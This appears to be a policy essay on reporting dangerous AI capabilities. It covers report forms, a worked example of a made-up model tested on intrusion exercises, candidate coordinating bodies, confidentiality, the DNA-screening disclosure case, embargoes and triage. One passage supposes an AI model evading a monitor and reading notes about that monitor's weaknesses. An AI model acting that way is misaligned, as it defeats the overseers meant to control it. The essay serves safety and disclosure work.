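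**A baseline** helps readers interpret the score. Comparing the model with earlier models shows whether the capability is new, and comparing it with people shows how much expertise it might replace. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend that evaluators state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how long they had and what they were paid, because a model looks more dangerous than it is when compared with bored or rushed experts.

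Under **reproduction**, the finder states whether anyone else has repeated the result and what someone would need to repeat it. In an invented example from O'Brien and colleagues, university researchers find that an AI tool can design viruses that might work, and the agency in charge then checks some of the designs in a Defense Department laboratory. Few findings will have that kind of confirmation when they are reported. "Nobody has tried" and "another team tried and failed" should be separate answers, since only the second counts against the finding.

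The coordinator also needs to know **who else knows about the finding**. An embargo is pointless if the finding is already on social media, and it has to be short if the finder is presenting the work next week. Organisations that receive flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that this information was critical for setting priorities, but of the forms surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Google's included a question about it. For a capability, the entry should cover whether the developer has replied, when the finder plans to publish, and any sign that someone else has made the same discovery.

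**Safeguards in place** affect how easily an ordinary user can reach the capability, so the coordinator needs to know about them. The finder should record which safeguards were active, whether anyone tried to get round them and how often the model refused. Ideally, someone tests the model both with and without safeguards. The unprotected version does not always do better. McCaslin and colleagues point to two tests on which OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them.

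The last field covers **sensitivity and requested handling**, which determine who may see the report. Finders should mark the sensitivity of each part separately, so that people who need a harmless summary can still read it when an attachment is dangerous. Finders can also ask the coordinator to hold the report until a certain date or to keep it from a particular company. The coordinator doesn't have to agree, but should tell the finder before handling the report differently.

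### What the existing templates lack

Several groups have published lists or templates that cover parts of this form. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts what developers know into three categories (development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations) and matches each to the people who should receive it. The AI Flaw Report, which Longpre and Appel describe, is for outside researchers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a standard meant to help developers meet new legal duties to report on models they use internally.

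| Template | Who fills it in | What is worth borrowing | What it lacks for a capability report |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' list | Developers and evaluators | Sensitivity marking, response plans, compute | Separate fields for elicitation, uncertainty, baselines and who already knows |
| Kolt and colleagues' framework | Developers | Lists of specific cyber and biological abilities, with a set of recipients for each category | Statistical uncertainty, who already knows, a version for outsiders |
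| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Developers and evaluators | Elicitation, uncertainty, baselines | Urgency and handling; anything beyond chemical and biological benchmarks |
| AI Flaw Report, from Longpre and Appel | Outside researchers | Steps to reproduce, timestamps, how often the behaviour occurs | A good fit for models that work as designed |
| Internal-use standard, by Delaney and colleagues | Developers | Counterarguments, reasons for omissions, comparison with public models | A short version for urgent findings; a version for outsiders |

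O'Brien and colleagues want a report to include the amount of computing power and training time used, the number and types of chips, how the chips were connected, and where they were located. These details could help a government estimate who else might soon build a similar model. They are much less useful to an agency that has to decide this week whether hospitals are at risk.

Kolt and colleagues come closer to what that agency needs. Their cyber list includes finding and exploiting flaws, writing malware, deceiving people, breaking encryption and self-replication. Their biology list includes how much a model improves on methods that do not use AI, and details of the testing team and its tools. But they do not specify when to report, and they assume the developer will do the reporting.

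STREAM is the best guide to describing a test. It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum and a standard for full credit, and a three-page template. Developers do not yet fully meet it. Reed and colleagues found that seven of the 23 criteria in their summary were unmet in all three reports they examined. STREAM measures only how well a developer describes its test, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it honestly. Because the standard is for reports published alongside a model, it has no field for asking a coordinator to keep information confidential.

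The AI Flaw Report is designed for someone outside the company who has seen a model misbehave and wants it fixed. The researcher names the policy that the flaw violates, which is often impossible for a capability because the model may not have violated any policy. The report also includes statistics on how often a set of prompts produces the unwanted behaviour, which would be just as useful for reporting capabilities.

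Delaney and colleagues ask developers to argue that a model is safe to use inside the company, with evidence about whether the model or a rogue employee has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. The developer must also present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion. A capability report would also benefit from including the finder's best reason to think the finding is less serious than it looks. The developer's full document is too long for a first warning, though, and even an update to it can take up to 14 days.

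Official templates do not fill the gap either. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission issued the template in November 2025 for providers that must report serious incidents. A developer that discovers a capability before anything has gone wrong has no incident to report on it.

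### What to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues would keep the model's architecture, training data, training techniques and fine-tuning techniques out of every report. These details are commercially sensitive, and a thief could use them to build a competing system. Kolt and colleagues would instead have developers give governments the architecture, data and training methods, and withhold them only from other companies and outside experts.

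The two positions suit different documents. A regulator following the industry may have good reason to study how companies build their models. A capability report is a warning that several agencies and companies may need to read quickly. Trade secrets would make it harder to pass on, and the coordinator can do its job without them.

The ban on fine-tuning techniques needs an exception. In O'Brien and colleagues' virus example, the researchers brought out the capability partly by fine-tuning the tool. Defenders would need to know that this was possible and how much effort it took. The form should exclude the developer's methods for making the model, but include a general account of what the finder did to it afterwards.

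Finders should also leave out the dangerous output, such as working attack code, a genetic sequence or a laboratory protocol. One of the first questions in FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, is whether the report involves sexual images of children, because possessing them can be a crime even for someone who is reporting them. If it does, the system directs the finder to the proper authorities and does not accept the submission. A capability form could have a similar check for dangerous output before the first upload box. The finder would write only that the evidence exists and who holds it, and the coordinator would arrange for a specialist to see it.

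The finder can still convey severity by describing how far the model got, how often it succeeded, how much skill and money the user needed, and how many people depend on the kind of system it attacked. The finder might tell defenders, for example, that a model took control of a fully updated and widely used mail server in three of ten attempts, in under two hours and for less than $200. Only the people who maintain the server would receive the product's name, the flawed code and the steps of the attack.

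Biology calls for more caution because even a general description can point towards a method. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample question with the pathogen, the property to be enhanced and the laboratory steps all blacked out. Readers can still see that the model had to write a detailed protocol, and roughly how long a good answer would be. Where even that reveals too much, they suggest that an independent body, such as a government AI institute, check the evidence and confirm in writing that the details support the conclusion. Readers would then have to trust the institute instead of relying on the developer's word alone.

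Some defensive information is also sensitive. Delaney and colleagues would put a developer's precautions against its own staff in a separate confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use them as a guide. They also recommend considering whether a misbehaving AI system could read the report. If a model has learned to evade a monitor, the developer should not store a description of the monitor's weaknesses where the model can find it.

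Too many omissions can make a report useless, and a reader may not be able to tell a deliberate omission from work that nobody did. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to explain each omission. They cite METR, which said openly that it had skipped some sabotage tests on OpenAI's GPT-5 because the model was not yet capable enough to make them necessary. On a short form, the options "unknown", "not tested" and "withheld" would serve the same purpose. Security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI complained that some questions had no "unknown" option.

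### A common core with added parts

A developer can state how much compute it used, what the model does without safeguards and what protections it plans to add, but an outsider can report only how the model behaved. Outsiders would have to guess or give up if a form required everything the developer knows. A form that required only what outsiders can see could let developers withhold the facts that defenders most need.

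All finders could fill in the same ten core fields, with a line or two for each. Only four would be required to submit the form: a way to reach the finder, the system, what it did and who already knows. Those four answers are enough for a notice within 72 hours. The finder could mark the other six as unknown and return to them in the fuller report.

FLARE-AI shows that this kind of design is workable. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and it hides questions that do not apply. The finished report is machine-readable, so the finder does not have to retype it for each organisation. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. When they released the system in July 2026, it was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive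 reports from it. There is little evidence yet on whether it brings in more or better reports.

After the core, each type of finder would add what only they are likely to know:

| Finder | Added fields |
|---|---|
| Developer | Training compute; results without safeguards; whether unreleased models have the capability; who can use them; current and planned protections; release date |
| Contracted evaluator | Length and type of access; limits the developer placed on testing; whether the developer disputes the result |
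| Government evaluator | Classification level; a version of the conclusion that people without clearance can read |
| Independent researcher | Type of account; skill and money needed; how often the model refused; where the logs are |
| Early customer or civil society group | Setting; number of cases; whether the finder saw them directly or heard about them from others |

The contracted evaluator's part of the report would reveal disagreements. McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers to describe notable disputes over how to interpret a result, but an evaluator with its own form would not have to rely on the developer to mention them. The evaluator should also report limits on its testing, because finding nothing after three days with a model is much weaker evidence than finding nothing after three months.

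O'Brien and colleagues want a way to check reports and penalties for inaccurate ones. Penalties make sense for a developer that misstates its own test results, but it would be unfair to penalize an outsider for a wrong guess about how a model works inside. That is another reason to keep questions about a model's inner workings off the outsider's form.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A university team gives a public model, Model B, some added tools and sets it 20 simulated intrusion exercises. It completes 14. Its predecessor, Model A, completes 5. The team sends this report:

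| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finder and contact | University security group; name and telephone number of the lead researcher |
| Model and version | Model B, through the developer's programming interface; exact version recorded; tests ran 3–14 March |
| Access and elicitation | Ordinary paid account. Added tools: a command line, a network scanner and a file for notes. No fine-tuning. One attempt per exercise, two-hour limit. Three weeks' work and about $900 |
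| Task tested | Starting from an ordinary user's account, gain administrator control of a small practice network with no active defenders |
| Result and uncertainty | 14 of 20 (70%); 95% interval 48.1% to 85.5%. Results for each exercise attached |
| Baseline | Model A with the same tools and limits: 5 of 20 (25%); 95% interval 11.2% to 46.9%. Model B without the tools: 6 of 20. No human baseline |
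| Reproduction | Nobody outside the team has tried. Exercises and logs available to the coordinator and the developer |
| Who already knows | Five team members; the developer, which has acknowledged the report. Conference paper due in eight weeks |
| Safeguards in place | Normal public safeguards. Model B refused two exercises, which count as failures. The team did not try to get round the refusals |
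| Sensitivity and handling | Any defender may see this form. Tools and logs only for the coordinator's technical staff and the developer |

The intervals come from Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. If a model completes a share *p* of *n* exercises, the ends of the interval are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Model B, *p* is 0.7 and *n* is 20, which gives 0.6678 ± 0.1867, or about 48% to 85%. For Model A, *p* is 0.25, which gives 0.2903 ± 0.1784, or about 11% to 47%.

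The two intervals come close to overlapping but don't, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is much less certain. The observed gap is 45 percentage points, but combining the two intervals by a standard method gives a range of about 14 to 66 points.

Both models attempted the same 20 exercises, so the strength of the evidence depends on which ones each model completed, as well as on the totals of 14 for Model B and 5 for Model A. The attached results for each exercise show this. If Model B completed all five that Model A did, plus nine more, a split that lopsided would occur about 0.4% of the time if the models were equally good. If Model A's five were all exercises that Model B failed, the figure would be about 6%, and the coordinator should be more cautious.

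The report shows that Model B is better than Model A at these exercises with these tools, and that someone with an ordinary account, three weeks and $900 can get this result. The tools seem to matter a great deal, since Model B completed only 6 exercises without them. A developer that had tested the model without tools could easily have missed the capability.

The result does not show that Model B could break into a real company, where people and software watch for intruders, or that it is as good as a human expert, because no people attempted the exercises. The intervals are calculated as if the 20 exercises were a random sample of similar tasks, so if eight of them depend on the same trick, the true uncertainty is larger. If the solutions were online, Model B's training data may have included some of them. If the team spent its three weeks adjusting the tools to suit Model B, the comparison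 favors Model B even though both models had the same tools.

The team could address several of these problems by writing new exercises. If Model B completed 56 of 80, still 70%, the interval would narrow to between 59% and 79%. Running the original 20 again would show how much the model varies between attempts, but not how it handles unfamiliar networks. The developer can fill in its own part of the form by repeating the exercises without safeguards and trying them on the model it plans to release next.

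## Choosing who receives reports and keeping them confidential

The university team in the Model B example can easily send its report to the developer, but there is no obvious office to receive it for everyone else who may need to prepare. A coordinator would fill that gap if finders trust it with confidential information. O'Brien and colleagues considered where in the US government to put one in 2024, but no office was an obvious choice, and several of their candidates have since become weaker.

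### Six candidates

O'Brien and colleagues want a coordinator with technical expertise, close relations with companies and defenders, impartiality and very strong security. Regulatory power matters too, but it can get in the way of trust. A regulator can make a developer answer questions, yet a developer will hesitate to volunteer bad news to an office that can fine it or stop its sales. Roughly, the candidates compare as follows:

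| Candidate | Expertise | Finders' trust | Independence | Security | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body (CAISSI) | Strong on testing models | Uncertain since 2026 | Weakened by White House ties | Enough for most reports | None |
| Cyber agency (CISA) | Strong on cyber, thin on biology | Good among infrastructure firms | Part of a security department | Long practice with companies' secrets | Little |
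| Export-control office (BIS) | Chips and export rules | Low, because it can punish | Part of the Commerce Department | Used to confidential filings | Considerable |
| Energy Department | Nuclear science, classified testing | Good among cleared specialists | Part of government, but no AI regulator | Strongest | Little |
| Industry forum | Strong, since members build the models | Good among members only | Weak | Depends on its members | None |
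| Independent centre | Good on software, would need other specialists | Probably highest among outsiders | Strong if its funding is secure | Weakest for classified material | None |

In the same month, three of the same researchers (Kraprayoon and colleagues) chose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to receive reports because it was then receiving test results under the executive order and knew the companies that supply computing power. The order has since been revoked, so only the second reason still applies. BIS also enforces export controls, so a finder who sent it weapons-related findings might be admitting to it that they had broken those controls.

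CISA already runs a system for sharing information about cyber threats among agencies and companies. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, also has duties in chemical, biological and nuclear protection. The department can exempt its advisory committees from the usual rules on open meetings, so a working group could discuss an unrepaired weakness in private. But after its staff cuts, CISA would struggle to take on a new national system.

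The Energy Department is the natural place to check a nuclear finding because it includes the National Nuclear Security Administration and has laboratories where cleared staff can test a model on classified questions. It is less suited to receiving other reports, because the office that Kraprayoon and colleagues had in mind was much smaller than the alternatives, and a graduate student without a clearance would probably hear little back.

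The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, is the most likely candidate among industry bodies to receive reports. O'Brien and colleagues could not tell how much it would let members share test results, and companies outside it might hear nothing. Antitrust law also limits what rivals can tell each other. Independent researchers face another problem, since the forum's members include the companies whose models they are reporting.

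Cybersecurity has relied on an independent centre, CERT/CC, since the late 1980s. Before then, according to an Aspen Digital paper by four employees of the communications company Comcast, some researchers published flaws immediately, some vendors denied them, and users suffered as a result. CERT/CC introduced predictable rules and later founded FIRST, an international forum of such centres, with an Energy Department team and others. For AI reports, Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest MITRE or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as the fallback if no government office takes the job. Both have run research centres with federal money.

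An independent centre would not need a new law or executive order, and it could hire people without waiting for security clearances. O'Brien and colleagues still prefer a government office, mainly because the reports would be so sensitive. An independent centre also could not require anyone to reply to it.

### Routing reports to the right people

A coordinator needs a narrow task and a wide list of contacts, as two proposals for new bodies show. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws in AI systems. A researcher would send one report, and the center would pass it to everyone in the supply chain who could help fix the flaw, including data providers, system developers and the hubs that distribute models. This would solve a problem for outsiders, who cannot know who needs the warning because companies often build general-purpose models into their products without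 telling the public. Many developers also offer only an email address, which makes anonymous follow-up difficult.

A capability report would need a different list of contacts. If a model has become good at attacking hospital networks, hospitals and the makers of their software most need to know, and they may never have used the model. The center could take on capability reports, but it would first have to build relationships with defenders in each sector.

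In the other proposal, a group of US senators suggested in 2024 that Congress consider an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. ISACs are usually private bodies through which companies in one industry exchange warnings. O'Brien and colleagues feared that an ISAC for all "AI risks" would receive too many reports to act quickly on the dangerous ones. They wanted a smaller team that dealt only with dual-use capabilities and had close relations with national security agencies. Existing ISACs could still save that team much work, since one message to the banks' ISAC reaches many banks.

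### CAISSI and the White House

In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute was perhaps the best candidate to receive reports. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does not regulate companies, so companies had less to fear from telling the institute bad news. The institute also led a consortium that included civil society groups. It has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

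On 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would start reporting to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent, had prompted the move and showed that the centre's leaders should be closer to the people making decisions on AI.

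ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story from 8 November, described the arrangement as informal, citing two former officials who asked for anonymity. Some critics told the AP that politics might influence the centre's work, and that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director, and of its last two, one left within days and the other within months. It has stopped publishing its test reports, and in August Congress began asking why.

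Neither story shows that the White House has changed a finding. White House involvement is not a defect in itself, since O'Brien and colleagues would put its science office on every working group. The bigger problem for finders is that the involvement is informal. A developer cannot tell which officials will read its report, or whether they will use it in an unrelated dispute with the company. A researcher who reports a dangerous capability in a politically favoured company's model cannot tell whether the warning will reach defenders, and may never find out, because the centre no longer publishes its results. Some researchers will prefer to go to a journalist for these reasons.

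Congress could fix much of this with a law that names the officials who may see incoming reports and requires the coordinator to forward urgent ones without waiting for political approval. The law could also require the coordinator to publish how many reports it received and forwarded each year. Incidents already have a separate route to the White House. Its AI task force made reporting them mandatory in October, though without stated penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force also put a War Department official in charge of designing the process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

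Until Congress acts, the most promising arrangement is probably to split the work between two bodies. An independent centre would take reports from outside researchers and civil society groups, while a government office would take them from developers and arrange classified checks. Finders would not have a single place to send reports, but if both bodies used the same form and forwarded misdirected reports to each other, choosing the wrong one would delay a report by only a day or two.

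### Confidentiality tools and their limits

Finders will want to know who besides the recipient can read their reports. Anyone can ask a US agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. O'Brien and colleagues would rely on the act's fourth exemption, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. That exemption suits a developer's report, but it may not cover the Model B report, because a university's test results are not obviously anyone's commercial information. Congress might have to write a separate exemption for them. Even then, an exemption only lets an agency refuse public requests. It doesn't prevent leaks, and it offers little protection against court orders or questions from Congress.

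US agencies use the category "controlled unclassified information" for material that is sensitive but not secret. O'Brien and colleagues mention a strict version for details of critical infrastructure, which the government shields from public requests and mostly does not share with outsiders. Such strict handling can defeat the purpose of a capability report, because the people who have to act on it, such as a hospital's software supplier, are often outsiders who may not be allowed to read it.

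The Traffic Light Protocol is a looser system that security teams use all over the world. The sender puts a colour on a document to show how far it may travel:

- **Red:** only the people who receive it directly.
- **Amber:** their organisations, and clients who need to know.
- **Green:** the wider professional community.
- **Clear:** anyone.

The university team could mark its form green and its tools and logs red. The labels are quick to apply and easy to understand, but they have no legal force. They work because a team that ignores them stops receiving warnings, and losing future warnings does little to deter someone who only needs to leak a secret once.

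Contracts offer firmer commitments. In an information sharing and access agreement, a finder promises accurate and complete information, and agencies promise to keep it secure, use it only for agreed purposes, and withhold it from third parties such as the finder's competitors. The agreement also specifies what happens after a breach, starting with immediate notice to the coordinator. O'Brien and colleagues note that Homeland Security has a standard text that others could adapt. These agreements suit the few large developers that would report repeatedly, but a researcher with a single finding is unlikely to have a lawyer to negotiate one. Even for a developer, the limits on use apply only as far as the law allows, so a prosecutor might still get the report.

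Encryption protects a report in transit, but not from the coordinator's own staff. An anonymous report can still reveal who wrote it. If four evaluators tested an unreleased model in March, the test dates and a description of the tools may be enough to identify the author. The coordinator can reduce this risk by removing such details before forwarding a report and by storing names and findings in separate systems. But anonymous reports are harder to check, and one person can pose as several. O'Brien and colleagues list fake accounts among the problems that still need research.

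All of these tools work better when fewer people see the sensitive parts. Under a need-to-know rule, a power company would learn that a model can now attack a certain kind of control system and which precautions to take, but not who found this out or which prompts they used. O'Brien and colleagues would keep testers' personal details and the specifics of response plans inside the coordinating office or the agency leading the response. The drawback is that someone has to decide what each defender needs, and a defender who never sees the evidence cannot notice that the coordinator has misjudged it.

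### The coordinator as a target

A successful coordinator would hold a list of the most dangerous AI capabilities and notes on which defences are not ready. Spies and criminals would want that list more than almost any single company's files. Fear of leaks already discourages developers from reporting, although developers also leak information themselves, as Anthropic did when it left a draft about Mythos Preview unsecured.

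The coordinator can best protect sensitive information by holding less of it. If the form leaves out trade secrets and dangerous output, anyone who stole the reports would find warnings but few instructions for causing harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest telling companies openly that the government does not want their trade secrets. The coordinator could also delete details once defenders no longer need them.

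If finders keep the evidence, the coordinator depends on their security, which may be worse than its own when the finder is a university group. The evidence can also become unavailable if a company closes or a researcher stops replying. For the most serious findings, a classified laboratory could keep the only copy offline.

### How researchers warned DNA companies in secret

The best-documented private warning about an AI capability comes from biology. Companies that make DNA to order check each request against lists of dangerous sequences. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann ran a computer study to test whether AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of a toxin that these checks would miss. Most of the altered versions got through.

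The two men first told the leaders of the companies at risk. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they worked directly with the chief executives and chief scientists of Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, two leading suppliers. The first test included four companies, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). Horvitz was preparing for a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington that October. The biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council brought the paper to the workshop and advised the researchers not to distribute it. Microsoft's internal report is dated 27 October.

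The group then grew slowly. Jacob Beal joined from RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, and others came from the screening industry, a British university and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva. They argued about how dangerous the information was and whom they could safely tell. They decided they could tell anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because such a person was already close enough to the problem. This test is a sensible way to avoid pointless secrecy among experts, but it cannot be the only one, because a capable attacker would also pass it.

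Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's head of security, Charlie Bell, about how software companies deal with flaws that nobody has patched. The team based its process on the computer emergency response teams that handle such flaws. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work that included regular meetings, repeated attempts to get past the screening, and finally a software update for DNA companies around the world.

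*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), the full study, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, just over 23 months after the internal report. The secrecy had ended earlier, since Microsoft lists a preprint from December 2024. The update greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the original proteins.

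When the researchers published their work, they arranged tiered access to the sensitive data. Microsoft reports that *Science* now treats this approach as a model for publishing sensitive research. Microsoft also says the project led to a change in peer review.

The case shows that a private warning can reach competing companies and lead to a repair before publication. How much harm it prevented is less certain. A later laboratory study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, notes that the severity of the weakness remains unclear because the original researchers made none of the proteins. An expert who spoke to the Science Media Centre thought it would be harder to predict dangerous proteins that do not exist yet. In July 2026, the original team discussed what sequence-based screening can be expected to do now that AI can assist protein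 design, in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026).

The conditions were also unusually good because there were few companies to warn, they already met in an industry consortium, and the finder was a large firm whose calls their chief executives would take. A doctoral student with the same result would have needed a coordinator to reach those companies.

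### When an embargo should end

The DNA companies also had software they could update. A patch gives an embargo a natural end, but no patch exists for most capabilities. If a model becomes much better at deceiving bank staff over the telephone, for example, banks can retrain people and add checks for months without ever finishing, so the embargo has to end at some other point.

The embargo could end when the main defenders have taken the steps they agreed on at the start. The coordinator would have to write those steps down early, for instance that the ten largest banks will require a second person to approve big transfers. Otherwise the slowest defender could decide what counts as "ready". Regular reviews, perhaps every 90 days, would stop a developer from using the embargo to hide bad news indefinitely. At each review, the coordinator would need a reason to continue the embargo, and the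 finder could object.

An embargo may have to end sooner than planned, because secrecy does little good once someone leaks the finding, another researcher publishes the same result, attackers start using the capability, or a rival releases a comparable model. In a hypothetical biology case from O'Brien and colleagues, forecasts suggest that many more people could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. The DNA team needed ten months, so an embargo of that length might just fit within that window if the defenders began work on the first day.

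Telling more defenders also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a probability *p* of leaking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* organisations leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance would be about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200, roughly the number in Project Glasswing by June 2026. Because the risk grows with the number of organisations, an embargo that includes many of them should be planned to be short.

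Aspen Digital proposes giving defenders access in stages to models with strong hacking skills. Public rules would set who gets early access, in what order, and with what duties, such as secure handling and sharing lessons with others in the sector. Defenders in the first group could begin repairs before the capability spread. Aspen Digital argues that no developer knows enough about the equipment in power grids, factories and telephone networks to choose well alone, and that a firm with early access gains an advantage over its competitors. Comcast would be a strong candidate for early access, so its employees have an interest in the matter, but the argument also holds for companies that are not candidates.

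When an embargo ends, the coordinator can tell people that a capability exists and what to do about it, but keep the details that would help an attacker restricted for years, as in the DNA case.

### Reports that cross borders

A researcher in Kenya might find a dangerous capability in a Chinese model that threatens banks in Brazil. O'Brien and colleagues left such cross-border cases for later research. They asked whether the US and British testing institutes, which had already agreed to develop tests together, should also share results, and how differences in privacy and intellectual property law would affect that sharing.

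The easiest rule for finders is to report to the coordinator in their own country, or to an independent centre if there is none. The coordinator or centre would then send its counterparts a summary without names, trade secrets or dangerous details. Emergency response teams can build this kind of relationship through the FIRST network, even if their governments are not on friendly terms. Classified findings will be harder to share. Once the Energy Department has confirmed a nuclear result, it may be able to tell only close allies, and even a finder abroad who supplied the evidence might not learn the outcome.

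Fixes can also cross borders without a treaty between governments, as the DNA update did when it reached suppliers around the world through the companies and their consortium. This works when the defenders are a few firms with shared interests. It would be harder with hospitals, because there are tens of thousands of them, and hardest when the defender is a government that distrusts the sender. A US warning about a capability also reveals what American testers know, so officials will sometimes prefer to keep the information for their own use. An independent centre would be freer to pass the warning on.

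### Models that nobody can withdraw

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, for anyone to download. If a finder discovers a dangerous capability in such a model, the developer can stop distributing it and model hubs can remove it, but people who already have copies will keep them and can remove the safeguards or retrain the model. The DNA researchers faced this situation from the beginning because the design tools they used were open source. Their embargo could delay the news of what the tools could do, but it could not restrict access to them.

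A coordinator should therefore treat the weeks before an open release as the most valuable time to receive a report. In the invented biology case, academics test the design tool before its release, when the agencies can still ask the developer to restrict it to people at recognised institutions. An open release removes that option, but the other measures that O'Brien and colleagues describe remain available, including screening methods that do not depend on resemblance to known pathogens, closer monitoring of similar tools, and using the tool to design vaccines.

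Once the weights are public, the warning should go mainly to defenders. The developer should also be told, so that it can correct its documentation and test its next model, but others should be warned without waiting for its reply. The embargo should normally be short, because every other researcher with a copy can make the same discovery. The one good reason for a longer embargo is that the capability appears only after unusual fine-tuning or with tools that took months to build. In that case, most people with the model do not yet have the capability in practice, and the method for bringing it out is worth keeping secret even after the rest is known.

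## Sorting reports and deciding which need action

A coordinator cannot arrange an embargo, private warnings and a classified test for every report. It needs triage, which means sorting reports by urgency and sending each to the right defender. Security agencies already do this with software flaws, and O'Brien and colleagues recommended adapting one of their methods, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed SSVC, and CISA uses its own version.

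### CISA's decision tree

An analyst using SSVC answers a few questions about a flaw, choosing from two or three fixed answers each time, and then looks up the decision in a table. The guide from CISA (2022) has four inputs:

- **Exploitation:** "active" if there is reliable evidence that attackers are using the flaw, "public proof of concept" if a method of attack is publicly known, and otherwise "none".
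- **Automatable:** "yes" if an attacker can reliably automate every step from finding targets to breaking in, and otherwise "no".
- **Technical impact:** "total" if the attacker gains full control of the software or sees all the information on the system, and "partial" for anything less.
- **Mission and well-being:** "high" if an organisation's essential work depends directly on the software, or if an attack could do irreversible harm such as several deaths. Lesser cases are "medium" or "low".

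There are four possible outcomes. Track means nobody has to do anything yet except install the fix in the normal update cycle. Track* has the same timetable, but analysts watch the flaw more closely. Attend means supervisors get involved and may seek help or publish a notice, and the organisation should install the fix sooner than usual. Act means the organisation's leaders get involved too, and the fix should be installed as soon as possible.

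Suppose a flaw in hospital software gives an attacker total control, cannot be exploited automatically and rates "high" for well-being. It gets Track* if nobody knows how to exploit it, Attend once someone publishes a method, and Act once attackers use it.

The four inputs can combine in 36 ways, of which 18 lead to Track, 4 to Track*, 10 to Attend and 4 to Act. All four Act combinations require active exploitation. That makes sense for software flaws, because there are tens of thousands a year and attackers use very few of them. It would not work for capabilities, because a capability report is meant to warn defenders before anyone attacks.

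### Why O'Brien and colleagues preferred a tree to a score

The main alternative was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates a flaw's severity on a scale up to 10. O'Brien and colleagues objected that the scores are subjective and concentrate on technical severity, leaving out facts that matter to a decision, such as how widespread the flaw is. The scores also do not reflect how few flaws attackers are confirmed to have used, which was only about 1% of those disclosed in 2025, according to a finding cited by MSSP Alert.

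A reader given a score of 7.8 must also decide what to do. A decision tree gives the decision and shows the answers that led to it, so someone who disagrees can say which answer they think is wrong.

SSVC still depends on judgement. O'Brien and colleagues point out that one person might take "high" to mean about 10 expected deaths, while someone else might take it to mean 1,000 or more. They want everyone to agree on at least the order of magnitude each word stands for.

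CISA's tree is for deciding how quickly to fix a flaw. A coordinator also has to decide whether to take on a case, and CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* describes a tree for that. CERT/CC declines reports that are not credible. It is more likely to help when a flaw affects several suppliers, when those suppliers are not already dealing with it, when attackers would find it useful, and when public safety is at stake. A tree for capabilities needs CERT/CC's question about credibility as well as CISA's questions about urgency.

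### A version for capabilities

The version below has five inputs. The dividing lines are proposals, and a coordinator should revise them after a year of real reports.

| Input | Values |
|---|---|
| Severity: the likely harm if someone misuses the capability before defenders are ready | **Limited:** no deaths likely, and victims can recover. **Serious:** some deaths, or an essential service such as a hospital out of action. **Extreme:** 100 deaths or more, or the collapse of a system that millions rely on |
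| Ease of use | **Easy:** a small team with ordinary professional skills can get the result within a month for under $10,000. **Hard:** it takes more than that |
| Availability of the model | **Public:** anyone can buy access or download it, or will be able to within a month. **Restricted:** only the developer and approved users have it |
| Strength of evidence | **Claimed:** a description only. **Documented:** counts, logs and a baseline that a specialist can check. **Confirmed:** people independent of the finder have reproduced the result |
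| Time until others have the capability | **Short:** probably less than six months. **Long:** six months or more |

The 100-death threshold roughly matches the point at which O'Brien and colleagues would involve the president and the National Security Council. A model a month from release counts as public because defenders can do the most in those last weeks.

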